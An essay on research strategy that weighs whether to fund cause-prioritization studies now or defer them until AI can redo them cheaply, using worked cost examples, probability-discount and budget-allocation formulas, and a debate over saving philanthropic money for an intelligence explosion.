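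Decisions about AI are different because their dates move with AI progress, so it matters whether good advice comes first. Learning that AGI will come ten years later than expected doesn't settle that. The long timeline gives a good result for AI research only because it assumes that AI learns to handle conceptual questions long before it can do AI research alone. If learning to handle conceptual questions also took until 2050, people would make the decision without that help even after waiting 24 years.

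In the short timeline, a modest effort could change the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse have separately guessed that a deliberate push could bring automated macrostrategy forward by three to six months. With a six-month gain, the tool would be good enough in February 2027, but after a year of testing and adoption it would still arrive seven months after AI takes over AI research. If companies and governments also prepared in advance and cut that year to four months, the tool would be ready in June 2027, one month before that point.

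## What research is worth doing now if AI can redo it later?

A study can be useful in three ways. People can use it to make better decisions until somebody redoes the work. It can save later researchers the resources they would need to produce the same finding. And the work can have lasting effects on people, institutions or tools, for example by training a researcher or creating a dataset that developers use to test AI systems.

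Suppose a foundation gives away $10 million a year and pays $200,000 for a study of which grants do the most good. The study makes its grants 2% better, so each year's $10 million does as much good as $10.2 million would have without it. Suppose also that after three years, an AI system can produce the same findings for $5,000.

| Part of the value | Amount |
|---|---|
| Better grants for three years | $600,000 |
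| Saving to later researchers | $5,000 |
| Lasting effects (none assumed) | $0 |
| Cost of the study | −$200,000 |
| Net gain | $405,000 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from grants made before AI can redo the study, so delays are expensive. If the researchers take 18 months and the board takes six more months to act on the results, only one year of better grants remains. That year is worth $200,000, and the foundation gains only $5,000 overall.

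If the foundation makes no grants in those three years, the study is worth about $5,000 and the foundation loses $195,000. The size of its later grants doesn't change this. Suppose it inherits a fortune in the fourth year and starts giving away $1 billion annually. The findings are now worth $20 million a year, but the foundation could have bought them that year for $5,000, so having them already saves it only that amount. The replacement cost should include the time people spend checking the AI's version. Fifty hours at $100 an hour would double it to $10,000, still far less than the original study cost.

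### When the cap fails

The cost of redoing the study limits its lasting value only if somebody would actually redo it. Perhaps nobody would think to ask the question. If there is a 10% chance of that, already having the study is worth an average of $2 million, ten times what it cost, to the billion-dollar foundation in its first year of large grants.

Evidence can also disappear. If a company empties its cages in 2028 and nobody has measured the hens' health beforehand, an AI system in 2030 can't measure it, even if it can read everything ever written about caged hens. Some evidence takes years to collect, however clever the researcher is. Research on ageing depends heavily on following people for a long time, and trials of crops that could survive a nuclear winter take as long as the crops need to grow. A funder could therefore pay $40,000 now to have the hens examined and leave the other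 $160,000 of analysis until AI can do it cheaply.

Early findings may shape what people do later, even after better ones appear. Companies are now forming habits about how to treat AI systems, and those habits may be hard to change, which is one reason to study AI welfare now. Early mistakes can also do lasting harm. If one funder publishes a badly wrong moral weight for hens and others copy it into their models, later researchers may start from the wrong figure.

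Lasting effects can also be large enough to justify a study that looks unprofitable. Suppose doing the study teaches the foundation's staff how to check an AI's version, so the board can act on the next AI analysis six months sooner. If that analysis also makes grants 2% better, the extra six months are worth $100,000, half the cost of the study.

### Which questions to leave for later

*Which questions can't we punt?*, which Lizka Vaintrob posted in February 2026, applies similar reasoning to AI strategy. Researchers have far more open questions than they can work on, so they have to defer, or "punt", some of them. At some point AI will give them much more capacity, which could make research done today worth a small fraction of what it would otherwise be. The exceptions are research that helps before that point and research that makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better. So today's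 researchers should ask which decisions people will face in the next few years and what those people will need to know to decide well.

The essay defines this early period as ending a month or two after the world can do 100 times as much strategic research as it can today. Its rough guess is that this is five years away, with a range of about one and a half to 15 years. It recommends assuming that questions about later stages can wait unless there is a particular reason to work on one now. This rules out some questions in a field, but not the whole field.

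| Subject | Can probably wait | Worth studying now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living with superintelligent AI agents | Rules for managing weaker AI systems |
| Digital minds | Exactly how companies should respond to each kind of statement an AI makes about itself | Which systems might matter morally, when they might appear, and which early choices would be hard to reverse |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Concepts and coalitions that later negotiators might need |
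| Deals with AI | What goals a misaligned AI would need in order to prefer a deal to sabotage | Whether AI systems capable of making deals will arrive before people need to make them |
| Acausal trade | Detailed arguments about particular cases | Basic concepts, and whether any case could matter early |

The essay makes an exception for foundational questions, such as what kind of thing an AI system is. AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it learns to invent better ones, so people who improve the concepts now could make much of the later AI work more useful. In cause prioritization, this is a reason to ask now whether a single weight is a sensible way to compare species, and to leave further estimates of that weight for later. One reader doubted that foundational work belonged on the list, because it is slow and hard to evaluate. The worry is fair, since a funder may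 be unable to tell whether two years of work on concepts achieved anything.

There are reasons besides cost to keep a question for people. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* distinguishes questions that AI can answer well from questions that humans ought to answer themselves, and warns against mistaking either kind for the other. A donor might think that they should decide for themselves how much weight to give a hen's suffering, even if an AI could predict their choice.

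### The chance that AI makes the work redundant

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the argument works if people know which questions AI will take over, but that they usually don't. He imagined a question with a 50% chance of getting more than 100 times as much work from AI before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance of getting no appreciable extra work. A study done today would be worth less than 1% of its apparent value in the first case and all of it in the second, so on average it would lose about half its value.

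If p is the chance that AI work makes a study redundant, the study's value should be multiplied by about 1 − p. A question with a p of 0.5 is still the better choice if it is more than twice as valuable as the alternative. Ord thinks differences of that size between research topics aren't rare, so the chance that AI will redo the work is only one factor in choosing a topic.

The discount applies to what a study does after AI becomes able to redo it, since the decisions it improves before then are safe. If F is the value of the later decisions that the study would improve if nobody redid it, and c is the replacement cost, the study's expected legacy is

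(1 − p) × F + p × c

Suppose the findings would keep improving $10 million a year of the foundation's grants by 2% for another ten years. Then F is $2 million, and c is still $5,000.

| Chance that AI makes the study redundant | Expected legacy |
|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000,000 |
| 0.5 | $1,002,500 |
| 0.9 | $204,500 |
| 0.99 | $24,950 |
| 1 | $5,000 |

With a p of 0.9, the legacy alone slightly exceeds the study's $200,000 cost, even if the foundation makes no grants in the first three years. The $5,000 cap applies only if AI is certain to redo the work. But findings about grants may not stay useful for ten years. If they lose half their value because charities change, the legacy at a p of 0.9 falls to about $104,500 and no longer covers the cost.

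So it matters whether p can reasonably be higher than 0.9. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Ord, thinks it often can. He thinks that if technology advances enormously in many directions, work that is difficult now will eventually become very easy, and it can then be a safe bet that somebody will do it. He compares this to people before the industrial revolution predicting that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anyone reached the moon. He also expects people to build tools for strategic research before most of the radical changes arrive, because they are such an obvious thing to build.

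Ord accepts that p could exceed 0.9 for some questions, but not many. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best tools, or might need an answer early because others take time to accept a new idea. AI might also become superb at engineering while still poor at philosophy. This last possibility is easy to believe because current models are better at choosing AI experiments than at predicting which projects researchers choose.

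These obstacles also add up. Suppose four things each have a 90% chance of happening: AI can do the work well, somebody asks it to, decision-makers have access to the result, and they get it in time to act. If these chances are independent, p is only 66%. But p could still be well above 90% for a review of published trials, which AI can nearly do already and which many people will want.

A large amount of AI work doesn't guarantee a good answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents doing safety research could produce compelling but badly misleading assessments even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. The danger comes from tasks without clear criteria for success, which are common in cause prioritization. If a thousand AI reports all made the same mistake about animal minds, a careful human study would still be useful, though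 the reports might keep people from noticing the study.

Cotton-Barratt also objects to treating p as a simple discount. Work on a late-stage question matters mainly in worlds where AI help fails to arrive, so he thinks researchers should picture those worlds and ask how much their work could achieve there. Those worlds look worse overall, and he doesn't know whether that would make a good study more or less useful. If a study would do twice as much good there as in an average world, a p of 0.9 cuts its value to a fifth instead of a tenth. Ord agrees that this method is technically correct but finds it hard to apply when choosing topics. Both think people might be able to change p by helping the AI work happen.

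### Dividing a budget between questions

Ord also worked out how to divide effort between questions, assuming that returns are logarithmic. This means that each doubling of the work on a question adds the same amount of value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 achieves as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. If question i has importance vᵢ and gets effort xᵢ, the total expected value is

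Σ vᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) × ln xᵢ

An extra dollar on question i then adds vᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/xᵢ. If a dollar would add more on one question than on another, the funder should move money to the first until a dollar adds the same on both. At the best division, vᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/xᵢ is the same for every question, so the spending on each question, xᵢ, is proportional to vᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

For three equally important questions, a budget of $1.6 million should go as follows.

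| p | Relative effort | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $100,000 |

A question that AI will probably take over still gets a tenth as much research effort as one that AI certainly won't. If it were ten times as important, it would get the same amount. *Which questions can't we punt?* recommends a low-effort first attempt at deferred questions in case the judgement about AI is wrong, and Ord thinks his figures justify more work than that.

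Effort in the formula means everyone's work on a question, including past work. If other funders have already spent $300,000 on the question with a p of 0.9, that question has received three times its share, and the next donor should put money elsewhere. The best division also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value rises with the square root of effort instead of the logarithm, the best ratio is 1 to 0.25 to 0.01, so the third question gets almost nothing. Nobody has measured the returns to research on these questions well enough to know which assumption is more accurate.

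Ord also warned that he had simplified by assuming AI does either an overwhelming amount of work or none. A smaller amount would reduce the value of present research by less. If AI adds only five times as much work as people have done, and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar spent on human research is worth a sixth as much. A 50% chance of this reduces the expected value of a study by 42%.

### Ord's earlier essay on timing

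Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considered when to do research that later people might do better. He wrote that people foresee the distant future poorly, so someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may learn afterwards that another risk was greater, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers might also do the same work more easily with new tools. For these reasons, he thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

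He identified four reasons to do some work early:

- Course setting: changing a movement's direction does more good the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement: somebody who gets a degree or better habits early has longer to use them.
- Growth: an hour spent attracting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some research has stages that must follow one another, as builders have to finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next.

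Ord was least sure about serial depth, because he couldn't tell how many years ahead such research has to begin. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on the first three, and doing more of the research on specific risks in later decades. He made an exception for early research that helps with one of the first three, for example by showing whether a risk is real.

His timetable relied on surveys of experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Some forecasters now expect AI to pass that level within a few years. If they are right, a group that followed the 2014 timetable and left most of its direct research until the 2030s would start too late. Anyone who defers a question today could also start too late. One reader partly anticipated this at the time, noting that if AI could arrive in either 10 or 50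 years, early research would be a much larger share of the total in the 10-year case.

The balance of Ord's reasons has changed too. People are less nearsighted about decisions two years away than about decisions 30 years away, which favours direct research now. But the argument about later tools is much stronger than it was in 2014. The case for growth by recruiting people looks weaker, because a campaign that doubled the number of researchers in five years would finish at about the time *Which questions can't we punt?* guesses research capacity will have grown a hundredfold. In the more recent *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can pin down when AI will have transformative effects, and that this uncertainty should affect the whole portfolio of work on the transition. A funder could therefore pay for some research that is useful only if those effects come late, and some that is useful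 only if they come soon.

### Leaving directions for AI researchers

Even an unfinished study might be valuable if AI can continue it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues this about alignment. Some approaches, such as work on decision theory, would take people decades to make practical. But with even an incomplete research programme, people can tell future AI systems what to work on and rely less on the AI's own judgement about what matters. The better they understand the subject, the better they can direct AI, so partial progress is worth making even a few months before AI takes over the research.

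This argument has some support from mathematics, where OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already stated precisely. Someone could start writing a list of precisely stated problems in cause prioritization now.

One objection from readers was that the work is wasted if no AI ever takes it up, so researchers who want AI companies to continue it have to convince the people who control the computing power. One reply was that convincing them hardly matters as long as companies sell access to their best models, since outside researchers can then pursue their own ideas. Others thought that companies might keep their strongest systems for themselves or sell them only to large customers. A small research group might then have excellent instructions but no access to a system that could carry them out.

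One critic thought that short timelines cut the value of such research about tenfold, because it takes time away from work with immediate uses. The critic also warned that a flawed programme could entrench bad ideas, and that researchers have an obvious motive to believe an argument for continuing their current work.

These objections are much weaker against a short set of directions than against a long research programme. A foundation that wants AI to study animal minds in 2030 could pay $10,000 now for a clear statement of the question, the evidence that would count on each side, and examples of good and bad answers. This might provide most of the guidance that a $200,000 study would, and if AI never studies the question, the foundation loses only $10,000. Researchers should also start with the parts that are hardest for AI. One reader suggested finding out whether an approach can work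 and developing a way to check it, so that AI can do the rest. Work that mainly needs a lot of programming can usually wait.

### Problems that research may not solve

The argument for deferring questions assumes that somebody will eventually answer them. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* disputes that this will happen in time. It considers problems that would remain even if AI did what people intended, including the welfare of AI systems, the gradual loss of human influence and the possibility of serious moral error. It argues that people have made very little progress on some similar philosophical problems in 300 years, so another ten years probably won't be enough. And people would have to solve several of these problems, because getting even one wrong could be catastrophic. If there were four, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved in time, the chance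 of solving them all would be about 6%.

Its author prefers four other approaches: studying which research would help with all the problems at once, pausing development of the most advanced AI, building AI of roughly human ability to help before going further, and steering more powerful AI towards solving the problems itself. On balance, the author favours a pause, but doubts that people can achieve one or that it would necessarily help. One difficulty with steering AI towards a solution is that knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee acting on it. According to the essay, nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues.

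This is a good argument against funding a study that is useless unless it solves a deep problem. If the foundation's study had only a 5% chance of improving its grants by 2%, three years of better grants would be worth $30,000 on average, much less than the study's cost. But a study can improve a decision without solving a deep problem. A foundation doesn't need a theory of consciousness to learn that one hen campaign reaches twice as many hens as another for the same money. Even on moral questions, research might show that a grant is a good choice under most plausible views.

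Some of the listed problems may also be easier than the essay suggests. One reader thought most of them were solvable, and that getting AI systems to care about animals, for instance, was more a governance problem than a philosophical one. If so, funders may get more from research on how institutions could adopt a policy than from further research on whether the policy is right.

AI may also be unable to solve a problem that people can't solve. If so, p, the probability that AI will make earlier work redundant, is low, but the earlier work is also worth little because it doesn't lead to an answer. Funders should then look for choices that have acceptable results whichever answer is right, such as grants they can stop.

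### Hire researchers, improve the tools or save?

A funder with $200,000 to spend on cause prioritization could hire researchers now, pay to improve AI tools, or invest the money and buy AI research later. Hiring makes sense when somebody will use the results soon. The foundation's $200,000 study returned $605,000 of value because $10 million of grants depended on it every year.

Who to hire depends on which tasks AI can do at low cost. Africa, writing about alignment research, thinks funders should stop paying for the capacity to carry out projects and invest heavily in senior researchers who are good at choosing directions, along with the infrastructure they need. He doesn't expect AI to replace their judgement within 18 months. The same advice probably suits cause prioritization, where choosing a good question is still hard to automate, unlike reviewing the literature. But a field that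 hires only senior people has nobody to replace them if AI progress stalls, so it is useful to keep some junior posts.

Improving AI tools can improve many decisions at once. Suppose that reliable AI analysis would make grants 2% better, and that spending $200,000 on tests and expert-rated examples would make it available a month sooner. That month would be worth about $17,000 to a foundation that gives $10 million a year, far less than the project costs, but about $1.7 million to 100 such foundations together. Tools are therefore a better investment for a large funder or a group of funders than for one foundation considering only its own grants. The estimate is too high if an AI company would have built the same thing anyway. Doing a human study now can also help, since developers can later test whether an AI that hasn't seen the study reaches equally good answers.

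Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, makes the case for saving. They think a philanthropist who takes advanced AI seriously could expect investment returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times. They think most of the money should then be spent during the intelligence explosion, when funders can buy AI labour instead of struggling to hire people. They suggest directing AI researchers to neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

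If the foundation had invested its $200,000 and earned a tenfold return in three years, it would have $2 million, enough for 400 AI studies at $5,000 each. It would probably run out of decisions for them to inform, but it could also spend the money on grants. Saving would then be better than the study, which is worth $605,000, as long as a dollar in three years does at least 30% as much good as a dollar now. But a tenfold return is far from certain. If the chance of one is 20%, and the money otherwise earns 5% a year, the foundation would have $585,000 on average, slightly less than the study is worth.

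In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) argues that later dollars will do much less good. MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, but Carol N thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. Many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so their money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the area's funding. If they wait until that money has grown to $10 billion, it might be 1% of the area's annual funding of $1 trillion.

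If impact is proportional to a donor's share of funding, waiting cuts the foundation's impact by a factor of 50 despite the tenfold return. This estimate is too pessimistic, because it assumes that $1 trillion of giving achieves no more than $2 billion does. But the foundation's money does become less valuable as other donors give more. This is a weakness in the average above, because the foundation gets its tenfold return mainly in worlds where AI has also made other donors rich, when charities need the extra money least.

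Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, puts the objection more strongly. He thinks that by the time the savings pay off, either AI will have killed everyone, people will have lost control of it, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. Carol N traces the disagreement partly to different aims. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so money could still do a lot of good after the immediate danger has passed.

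MacAskill and Carol N agree more about a third use of money, spending now on things that make later giving faster and better. MacAskill thinks this often looks best. Carol N agrees but says ordinary grants already do much of it, because new organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and funders need practice before they give away huge sums. MacAskill also worries that if philanthropy can only grow through a series of real-world lessons, a funder who waits for AI may have plenty of cheap research but no experience of acting on it.

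Savers also have to trust their future selves. MacAskill and Davidson discuss irrevocably handing the money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution, in case the donor's values change. This protects the money if the donor loses interest in animals, but it could also stop the donor from changing the plan after learning something new.

Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, because they can usually give everything they have to today's best opportunities without exhausting them. But a donor with $1 million to give can't justify paying for a $200,000 study alone. If the study made that money go 2% further, the gain would be worth only $20,000. If 30 such donors shared the results, the gain would total $600,000.
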